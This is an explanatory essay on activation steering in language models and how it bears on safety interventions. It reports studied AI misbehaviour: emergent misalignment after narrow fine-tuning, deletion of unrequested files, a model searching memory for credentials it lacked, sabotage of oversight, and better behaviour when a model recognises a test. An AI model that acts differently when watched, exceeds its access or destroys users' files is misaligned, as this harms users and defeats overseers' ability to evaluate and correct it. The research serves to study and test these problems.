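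A small component of a steering vector can matter a lot if the loss curves sharply along it. Suppose the vector is (10, 2), and the curvature of the loss is 1 along the first coordinate and 100 along the second. The second coordinate accounts for only 4% of the vector's squared length. But the curvature term in the loss is half the curvature times the squared distance, which is ½ × 1 × 10² = 50 for the first coordinate and ½ × 100 × 2² = 200 for the second. Azizi and colleagues removed the 15 directions with the strongest curvature from each steering vector, which usually removed 1% to 5% of its squared length. The corrected vectors outperformed the originals in all 25 tests on generated text.

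Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B refused 78% of a set of harmful requests. Adding a vector meant to strengthen refusal lowered this to between 36% and 44%, depending on the layer. The reversed vector gave 68% at one of these layers, still below the unsteered rate, while the corrected vector gave 98%. The curvature term is the same for a vector and its reverse, since (−2)² = 2², which would explain why flipping the sign was not enough.

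The evidence that steering along these high-curvature directions *reverses* behavior is weaker. Azizi and colleagues report that it left the unwanted token more likely than the wanted one on more than half of inputs, in all 36 combinations of model, task and layer. But random directions had the same result on 60% to 86% of inputs in most conditions, and in 19 of the 36 combinations the rate for high-curvature directions was no higher than 86%. The measure may partly reflect which token each model preferred before steering.

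### Shifts toward something unrelated

Subtracting a behavior's direction can also produce something that is neither the behavior nor its opposite. Probabilities sum to one, so any probability one word loses goes to other words, and the intended replacement may not be likely enough to receive it.

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) call this leakage in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*. One of their examples uses the phrase "He is my" and a direction that changes male words to female ones. Suppose the next word is "father" with probability 0.59, "mother" with probability 0.01 and "friend" with probability 0.40. A dose t lowers the logit of "father" by t, raises that of "mother" by t and leaves that of "friend" unchanged.

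| Dose t | father | mother | friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

A dose of 2 mainly makes the model write "friend", although the logit for "friend" has not changed. A researcher who tested only this dose might conclude that "friend" is the opposite of "father". At a dose of 6, probability has shifted from both words to "mother". An ideal edit would move probability from "father" to "mother" and keep "friend" at 0.40 at every dose.

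Park and colleagues observed this in Gemma 3 4B when they tried to change verbs to the third person. After a phrase ending "to build and", the edit should have replaced "maintain" with "maintains", but at intermediate doses the model gave much of the probability to "to". In MetaCLIP 2, a model that matches images with text, an edit from cats to dogs temporarily made a picture of a cat *and* a dog rank first.

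Leakage is small when nearly all the probability is already on the words the edit is meant to exchange and the direction favors those words over the rest. Park and colleagues also propose dual steering, which searches for the activation that reaches the desired concept score while changing the output distribution as little as possible. In their tests, it preserved unrelated outputs better than ordinary steering. However, they applied it only to the final representations, which directly determine the output probabilities, and most steering takes place in earlier layers.

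A vector can also change a researcher's measurement of a concept without changing the text much. Gangloff (*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, 2026) built difference-of-means vectors for mathematical concepts, such as groups and metric spaces, in two DeepSeek models. Gangloff then steered texts about one concept with the vector for a broader concept that includes it, and measured the concept's readout by running the finished text through the unsteered model.

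Steering worked only within a narrow range of strengths, and even there it changed the readout more than the content. Inserting one relevant sentence into a text raised the readout by 0.15 standard deviations, and a language model judge could detect the difference. Steering raised the readout by 0.21 standard deviations, but the judge detected almost no difference.

Adding and subtracting the vector had unequal effects. In the smaller model, adding it raised the frequency of the concept's name from 0.51 to 0.73 per 100 words at the highest usable dose, and subtracting it lowered the frequency to 0.33. The judge's scores reflected the subtraction but not the addition. At a moderate dose, subtraction lowered the judge's score by 0.18, compared with 0.11 for random directions, so more than half of the apparent removal may have been nonspecific disruption.

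Gangloff explains the weak effects by comparing each concept vector with the direction that most increases the probability of the concept's name. For mathematical concepts, the typical cosine similarity was only 0.01 to 0.02, so increasing the name's probability by the same amount with the concept vector would take a dose 50 to 100 times as large. For emotions, the average was 0.06 to 0.09, which may be one reason steering works better for them. Across 50 behaviors, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between how well steering worked and the size of the difference between positive and negative examples.

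### Four explanations for unequal effects

When adding and subtracting a vector have unequal effects, a feature at the other pole is only one possible reason. Inputs might also start closer to one threshold than to the other, the output might be near a limit, or the dose might simply be damaging the model. These explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | What subtraction should do | How to check |
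|---|---|---|
| Pairing | Produce one particular behavior, most strongly on inputs without A | Inputs that naturally show this behavior lie beyond the neutral point |
| Off-center neutral point | Take effect at a different dose from addition | Results for inputs with different starting positions line up when plotted against their final positions |
| Saturation | Have more effect than addition if A is already near its maximum | The asymmetry shrinks in logits and reverses for inputs near the other limit |
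| General damage | Change the output in many of the same ways as addition | Random directions of the same length have similar effects |

The distance between the neutral point and zero matters for ablation but not for steering. The effect of steering depends on how far the input starts from each threshold. For example, if neutral inputs are at 0, A's readout begins at 1.5, and B's begins at −0.5, then adding 1 has no effect, while subtracting 1 gives a B readout of 0.5. A researcher might wrongly infer that the direction controls only B, even though adding 2 would have produced A.

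Saturation can make one sign look ineffective even when the vector moves the logits equally in both directions. If a model shows a behavior with probability 0.95, raising its logit by 2 increases the probability by 4 percentage points, to about 0.99, while lowering it by 2 reduces the probability by 23 points, to about 0.72. This may be why sentiment steering weakened a prompt's own sentiment more effectively than it strengthened it, since answers to positive prompts are probably already quite positive.

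**General damage** should be similar for both signs. In the model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, a small dose α raises the average prediction loss by about ½ × Var(M) × α², where Var(M) is the variance of M(z) over possible next tokens. In the example with sad texts as negatives, the variance is 0.2, so doses of 0.5 and −0.5 both raise the loss by about 0.025. The sign of a small dose doesn't matter in this theory because it assumes a perfectly trained model, for which any change makes the predictions worse. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same U-shaped curve around zero in eleven real language models.

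At very large steering strengths, whether positive or negative, the steering vector overwhelms the activation, and after normalization the output depends only on the vector and not on the prompt. The words that appear are often related to the concept, but they may mean the opposite of what was intended. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered strongly toward "lying", for example, "truth" was among the most likely next words. An opposite word at an extreme steering strength is therefore weak evidence that the model has a feature for the opposite concept.

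What counts as a large steering strength also varies by layer within a model. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) used the same range of strengths at several layers of a 2-billion-parameter model. The text became incoherent at layer 24. The paper attributes this to the method's scaling, which applied about 2.5 times as much force there as at layer 22.

The steering method also affects the damage. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues counted a setting as degenerate if it more than doubled the average length of the answers, usually because the model was repeating itself. This happened in 58% of settings when they added the average activation for a concept and in 30% when they first subtracted an average over random sentences. For conceptors, the rate was 13% when they blended the result with the original activation and 38% when they replaced the activation entirely, although replacing it was more effective.

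The average of the changes from adding and subtracting a vector estimates the effect common to both signs, and half the difference between them estimates the effect that depends on the sign. In the refusal experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, adding the vector lowered refusals by 34 to 42 percentage points and subtracting it lowered them by 10. If the vector was added and subtracted at the same strength, the common effect was a fall of 22 to 26 points and the sign-dependent effect was 12 to 16 points. General damage, or curvature of the kind Azizi and colleagues describe, therefore probably mattered more here than the two signs having opposite effects.

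In the sentiment results, by contrast, most of the effect changed with the sign. These results fit a two-sided axis well but do not establish one, because the researchers used negative sentences to build the vector, so those sentences lie further along the subtracted direction by construction. A two-sided axis also requires neutral sentences to lie between the positive and negative ones. In Bal's toy model, where the features are known, forcing a latent to a negative value produced the feature at the other pole. To show this in a language model, researchers would need to find inputs that naturally lie beyond the neutral point and check that subtraction makes the model treat other inputs as it treats those.

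## Whether pairing undermines safety interventions that suppress a behavior

AI developers already steer commercial models in safety research, to counter unwanted traits and to find out how a model would act if it didn't recognize that it was being tested. Both uses assume that steering against a direction removes what that direction represents without adding anything else.

If sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and needless contradiction are opposite ends of one axis, subtracting sycophancy could make the model argumentative. If the feature at the other end is useful, such as a readiness to correct mistakes, ablating the axis would remove that too. Monitoring could also fail, because a latent that activates only at the sycophantic end stays at zero however argumentative the model becomes.

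Whether a steering axis has one feature or two seems to matter little if steering reduces sycophancy and makes nothing else worse. A developer can test the steered model on prompts that weren't used to choose the intervention, and can show that random directions of the same length don't have the same effect. But a developer who doesn't know which feature lies at the other end of the axis may not think to test for it.

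### Latents behind emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that appears after narrow training. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, give an example in which GPT-4o, after training on bad car-repair advice, answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, looked for the cause with an SAE of 2.1 million latents:

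1. They ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after the bad training, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen.
2. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 latents.
3. They kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

The strongest of the ten latents, which the paper calls the toxic persona latent, activates on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the models trained on bad advice.

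The ranking covered only latents that had become more active, so this analysis never checked for features that opposed misalignment and had weakened during training. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, from December 2025, tested the 1,000 latents whose activation had fallen most by adding each one back to the misaligned models. Several of them restored normal behavior. The latent whose activation had fallen most worked best, bringing both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in every misaligned model. OpenAI calls it the assistant persona latent, and it fires most strongly at the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

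The assistant persona latent opposes the toxic persona latent in its effects, but the two are probably not ends of one axis. If they were, subtracting one would be the same edit as adding the other. But many of the latents that restored good behavior had only a limited ability to make the original model misaligned when the researchers subtracted them. A language model that compared the answers described those with the assistant persona subtracted as "creative, abstract, and whimsical", which does not suggest malice. OpenAI concludes that the toxic persona latent drives misalignment and the assistant persona latent protects against it.

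The asymmetry may also arise because a short round of bad training is easy to undo, so many different steering directions could restore the model's usual behavior while few could break it. Among the ten best restoring latents, one responds to notices full of grief and another to quotations in official announcements, and neither has an obvious connection with good advice. OpenAI measured opposing effects but does not report cosine similarities between the two groups of latents, which would show directly whether any of them form antipodal pairs.

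Two other results in the earlier paper are mainly an argument against relying on a single behavior test. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o to cheat on programming tasks, and it scored 0% on their main test of misalignment. Broader behavior tests did catch the problem. The model did worse than a comparison model on tests of deception and sabotaging oversight, and its toxic persona latent was more active. In another experiment, the latent became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. An internal measurement can help researchers choose which other tests to run.

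Retraining can suppress a model's broad misalignment without fully removing the narrow behavior that caused it. Wang and colleagues retrained a model that had become misaligned by learning to write insecure code, using correct health advice as the new training data. After 35 training steps, only 0.5% of its answers on the main test were misaligned. But at the end of retraining, it was still more likely to write insecure code than a model retrained on secure code.

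### Persona and emotion vectors

Persona vectors, developed at Anthropic, are steering vectors for character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers can extract one automatically from a plain-language description of the trait, using a difference of means. Subtracting the vector suppresses the trait, even if fine-tuning introduced it by accident. Researchers can also use persona vectors to monitor a model.

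What replaces a trait when its vector is subtracted depends on the contrasting examples used to extract that vector. The textbook describes follow-up work that extracts two vectors for each of the Big Five personality dimensions, one per pole. Researchers can then test, for example, whether subtracting the extraversion vector has the same effect as adding the introversion vector. The opposite pole comes from a human theory of personality, and the researchers look for it directly instead of inferring it from subtraction.

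Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) uses persona vectors and emotion vectors to study destructive actions in coding sessions, such as deleting files the user had not asked the model to delete. Anthropic cut real transcripts off just before such an action, then steered an earlier version of the model as it continued them.

Steering with vectors for calm, positive emotions ("peaceful", "relaxed") made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect, as did persona vectors for traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist". Steering a model to be calmer, perhaps to make it more pleasant to work with, could therefore make it more dangerous.

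Anthropic reports these effects as the rate under positive steering minus the rate under negative steering. Subtracting cancels any damage common to both signs, but the result doesn't show which sign changed the behavior. Suppose destructive actions occur in 30% of runs with a vector added and 10% with it subtracted, a difference of 20 points. If the unsteered rate is 10%, only adding the vector had an effect, and if it is 30%, only subtracting it did.

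The card also reports that, in unsteered transcripts, positive-emotion vectors were more active before destructive actions than before moments when the model stopped to think, while negative-emotion and caution vectors were less active. This makes it more likely that the model uses these directions in ordinary operation. The card's evidence establishes that the vectors have opposing effects, but they need not lie on one axis.

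In one transcript, a model searched a computer's memory for login credentials that it lacked. Steering toward a latent for unsafe and risky code reduced the searching, and so did steering away from it. When steered away, the model never considered the search and pursued the task by ordinary means. When steered toward the latent, it often stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused. Measuring only the search rate would make the two interventions look equivalent, but the refusal rate distinguishes them. Anthropic suggests that the latent represents both the risky action and its bad connotations, so steering strongly toward it triggers refusal. No opposing feature is needed to explain why steering in either direction reduced the searching.

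### Inhibiting a model's awareness of tests

A safety test is less informative if the model detects it and behaves better as a result. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an attempt to address this by subtracting directions that represent test awareness. Researchers chose ten SAE latents, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content", and four vectors computed from pairs of contrasting prompts. They subtracted each one while the model worked through scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior.

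| Test | Mentioned being in a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, awareness inhibited | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to about 9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

As a control, the researchers steered with ten random latents on the honeypots. These had less effect on how often the model talked about being in a test, and they produced no misaligned actions. If each random latent ran on all 100 prompts, that is 0 in 1,000, so the true rate is probably below 0.3%. A rate of 8% is far above that. A single misaligned action in 100 is much weaker evidence, since a true rate of 0.3% would produce at least one about a quarter of the time.

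The random latents had the same length as the test-awareness latents, but not necessarily the same length as the four contrastive vectors, whose lengths Anthropic did not standardize. They are therefore a better control for the test-awareness latents than for the contrastive vectors.

The experiment did not check whether its vectors had opposing features. One vector contrasts an AI "undergoing testing" with an AI "having a conversation", so subtracting it pushes the model toward representing a conversation. Another contrasts testing with a prompt that describes no situation, so it has no definite alternative. Nobody specified an alternative for the SAE latents either, and their opposite directions might represent a real situation, an unrelated feature or nothing.

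The choice of opposite matters even when researchers intervene with prompts instead of steering vectors. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies a model that outputs a marker more often when a prompt resembles an evaluation. A system prompt stating that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker's frequency almost to zero. One stating that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because an evaluation can also take place during deployment.

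A vector for test awareness may also contain a direction for ethical conduct. If the vector were the average of the two, subtracting it would weaken both, and misaligned actions would increase even if recognizing a test had no effect on the model's conduct. Anthropic cannot rule this out but thinks it less likely, because neither the prompts nor the latents' labels refer to good or bad behavior. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) notes more generally that a joint change in awareness and safety does not show that one caused the other. Using random directions as a control does not solve the problem, because a random direction contains almost none of either component.

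Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, avoid much of this difficulty by training a model to behave differently in evaluations in a known and harmless way. Their model writes type hints, optional labels in Python code, more often in evaluations than in deployment. They computed a steering vector from the model as it was before this training, and it made the trained model behave in evaluations as it would in deployment. They could check this because they knew the correct deployment behavior. Anthropic has no such reference for Claude, so it cannot tell whether inhibition reveals how the model would act if it believed the scenario was real, or changes its behavior more than that belief would.

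Anthropic found that subtracting three vectors related to test awareness from an early version of Claude Mythos Preview moderately increased misaligned behavior. The increase was mainly in cooperation with human misuse, with limited effects on power-seeking and self-preservation. Random control vectors had smaller or nonsignificant effects. Anthropic built these controls in the same way as the vectors it was testing, but from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. Such a vector is a better control than a random latent because it also includes whatever is common to all contrastive vectors.

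Inhibition also seems to affect what a model writes more than what it represents. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes a blackmail scenario in which subtracting a test-awareness vector almost eliminated the model's written remarks about being in a test. The researchers then looked for unexpressed awareness using an activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's activations in words. Unexpressed awareness also fell substantially, but stayed fairly high.

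The remaining level is hard to interpret because the researchers examined 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if the description of any one token mentioned an evaluation. If the tool's descriptions wrongly mentioned an evaluation for 2% of tokens, independently, about 64% of transcripts would be counted as aware by mistake. The fall is more informative than the level, and it still means that a monitor reading only the model's written output would greatly overstate the intervention's effect.

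The same card reports that inhibiting test awareness left accuracy on two sets of biology questions about the same, so the vectors did not simply make the model worse at everything. By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that strong steering at some layers made Qwen3-32B return empty responses. An empty response contains no misconduct or sycophancy, so a test that counts only bad answers would score it as a success.

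Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also examines unexpressed awareness, but without steering. It describes applying a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into written descriptions, to transcripts that monitoring had already flagged. In some cases, the model represented a scenario as a test, never wrote this down, and behaved well. Unlike a single latent, a written description can mention either pole of an axis. But reading these descriptions alone does not establish that the awareness caused the good behavior.

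### When steering a trait changes refusal

In the test-awareness experiments, the overlap with safety behavior is only suspected. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) measured a similar overlap directly in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They steered six chat models with vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness, none of them chosen for a connection with refusal. They added and subtracted each vector at three strengths and recorded how often the model gave unsafe answers to harmful requests.

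Some vectors weakened refusal and others strengthened it, changing the rate of unsafe answers by up to about 50 percentage points in either direction. A vector that made unsafe answers more common when added tended to make them rarer when subtracted. The two effects cannot mirror each other exactly, because some models already gave few unsafe answers. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, gave them to only 4% of the requests without steering.

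To explain the effects, Li and colleagues computed a refusal direction r for each model, as the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They then removed each steering vector's component along r before using the vector, which applies directional ablation to the steering vectors instead of the model's activations.

The first column of results below shows the correlation, for one type of prompt, between a vector's cosine similarity to r and its effect on unsafe answers. The second shows how much the average change in unsafe answers shrank after the removal, averaged over three types of prompt.

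| Model | Correlation | Reduction in side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.15 | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.93 | 25% |
| Gemma 7B | −0.93 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.92 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −0.95 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −0.94 | 19% |

In every model except the smallest, vectors that pointed toward refusal made the model safer and vectors that pointed away made it less safe. Qwen models also refused more harmless requests when steered with a vector aligned with refusal, and fewer when steered with one opposed to it.

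The cosine similarity can predict the side effect well even though removing the shared component eliminates only about a fifth of it, if refusal depends on more than one direction. Suppose every trait vector has the same length, a component c along r and a component 4c along a second direction that affects refusal equally strongly, where c varies between vectors. The total side effect is then proportional to 5c. The cosine similarity with r predicts it perfectly, but removing the component along r leaves 4c, a reduction of only 20%.

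Li and colleagues suggest this kind of explanation, citing other work in which refusal occupies several dimensions. They also point out that later layers could recreate the removed component. In either case, one round of projection is not enough to make a steering vector safe. A developer who used projection would also have to check that the trimmed vector still changes the trait it was meant to change.

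The mirrored effects can occur without an antipodal pair. If a trait vector is 20% aligned with the refusal direction, adding it will push refusal one way and subtracting it will push refusal the other way, even if the trait has no opposite. For safety, partial overlap with many other features may be a more common problem than an exact opposite on the same axis, and a search for latents with a cosine similarity near −1 would miss this overlap.

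### How neutral a random direction is

The confident view relies heavily on random directions, which can themselves have consistent effects. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an OLMo model toward or away from social events in its stories and compared this with steering along one random direction. The random direction lowered the measure of social events by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and by 7.8 at twice that strength.

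The choice of baseline changes which sign of steering looks more effective. At the lower strength, positive steering was 23.7 points above the random direction and negative steering was 17.8 points below it, so positive steering seems to have the larger effect. But the random direction itself had an effect of −6.6 points. Compared with no steering, the effects were about +17.1 points for positive steering and −24.4 for negative, so negative steering seems to have the larger effect. A researcher looking for signs of pairing in an uneven response could conclude from the same data that either sign is stronger.

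With only one random direction tested, we can't tell whether −6.6 is typical of random pushes or specific to that direction. The paper calls this a limited control. Testing several random directions would give an average and a range, and a real effect should fall outside that range.

### A worked audit of "we suppressed sycophancy"

Sycophancy is a good test case because there are already hints of what might replace it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic exaggerated the changes between an earlier model and the new one by adjusting the scores that determine the next word:

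amplified logits = new logits + α(new logits − old logits)

Setting α = 0 gives the new model, and setting α = 1 doubles every difference from the old model. The amplified model was blunter, and sometimes offered a "reality check" when a user made a factual error. Anthropic suggests that excessive measures against sycophancy might lead to rudeness. Anthropic also found that latents for skepticism about supernatural claims became more active on sycophancy tests during the training of Claude Opus 4.6. Both results suggest that an audit should measure bluntness and skepticism, though neither shows that sycophancy and skepticism share an axis.

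Suppose a developer has found a sycophancy latent with a near-opposite partner, and reports that an intervention on their axis has suppressed sycophancy. The audit compares the unaltered model with these arms:

- **Ablate to neutral.** Move every activation to the axis's neutral point, estimated from prompts in which the user expresses no opinion.
- **Subtract.** Steer against the sycophancy direction at two or more doses, since the outcome can change with the dose.
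- **Ablate both latents.** Set the sycophancy latent and its partner to zero. An extra arm that ablates only the sycophancy latent shows what the partner contributes.
- **Random direction.** Add random vectors of the same length as the subtracted one, and average the results over at least ten of them.

Removing a random direction usually changes an activation very little, so it is too weak a control for ablation. The control for the ablation arms should instead be a random shift of the same size as the one the ablation causes. The rest of the model should run normally in every arm, so that the results include any compensation by later components.

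The prompts should have had no role in finding the latent or choosing the dose. Some contain a false claim by the user, which the model can agree with, correct or evade. Others contain a true claim, and disputing it is the opposite of sycophancy. Neutral prompts contain no claim and measure how often the model criticizes the user without reason. A standard set of questions measures general ability. The figures below are invented percentages.

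| Arm | Agrees with false claim | Corrects false claim | Disputes true claim | Needless criticism on neutral prompt | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 40 | 50 | 5 | 3 | 80 |
| Ablate sycophancy latent only | 14 | 75 | 5 | 3 | 80 |
| Ablate both latents | 14 | 56 | 2 | 3 | 79 |
| Ablate to neutral | 13 | 57 | 2 | 2 | 79 |
| Subtract, dose 1 | 5 | 91 | 31 | 24 | 78 |
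| Random, same length as dose 1 | 38 | 51 | 6 | 3 | 79 |
| Subtract, dose 4 | 10 | 24 | 9 | 6 | 43 |
| Random, same length as dose 4 | 13 | 26 | 8 | 5 | 45 |

If the developer reported only the first column, subtraction would look like the best method at either dose. The other columns tell the arms apart:

- **Removal** is the pattern when only the sycophancy latent is at zero. Agreement with false claims falls by 26 points, corrections rise by 25, and nothing else changes.
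- **Removal with the loss of a useful feature** appears when both latents are at zero. Agreement falls just as far, but corrections rise by only 6 points, because the model now evades 30% of false claims instead of 10%. The partner latent was apparently helping the model to correct people. Ablating to neutral has nearly the same result, as it should if the two latents cover the axis.
- **Reversal** is the pattern at dose 1. The model disputes almost a third of true claims and criticizes users who made no claim at all, while its general accuracy hardly changes. The random directions do none of this.
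- **General damage** is the pattern at dose 4. The model agrees with fewer false claims, but it also corrects fewer, and its general accuracy drops by almost half. Random directions of the same length do nearly the same, so the result has little to do with sycophancy.

With 200 prompts per cell, the fall from 5% to 2% in disputes of true claims could be chance, so it doesn't necessarily need an explanation. The rise to 31% is too large to be chance.

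The mix of prompts can also decide whether an intervention looks like an improvement. Count a response as right if it corrects a false claim or does not dispute a true one. The table shows the share of right responses for two mixes:

| Arm | Half of users' claims are false | One in ten is false |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 72.5% | 90.5% |
| Ablate sycophancy latent only | 85.0% | 93.0% |
| Subtract, dose 1 | 80.0% | 71.2% |

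Subtraction seems to help on a test set where half the claims are false, but it makes the model considerably worse if real users are right nine times out of ten. A sycophancy benchmark with only false claims would make subtraction look even better, since a model that contradicted everyone would get a perfect score.

These measures use only behavior, so a developer can detect a reversal without knowing how the network stores sycophancy. The hypothesis of an opposing feature is still the reason to include true claims and neutral prompts. The hypothesis also affects monitoring after release. If the monitor reads activations after the intervention, the sycophancy latent will be near zero whether the intervention removed sycophancy or reversed it, so a monitor that tracks only this latent cannot distinguish the two. Tracking the partner latent as well could reveal the reversal, provided the developer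 has first checked that the partner fires when the model is argumentative without the intervention.
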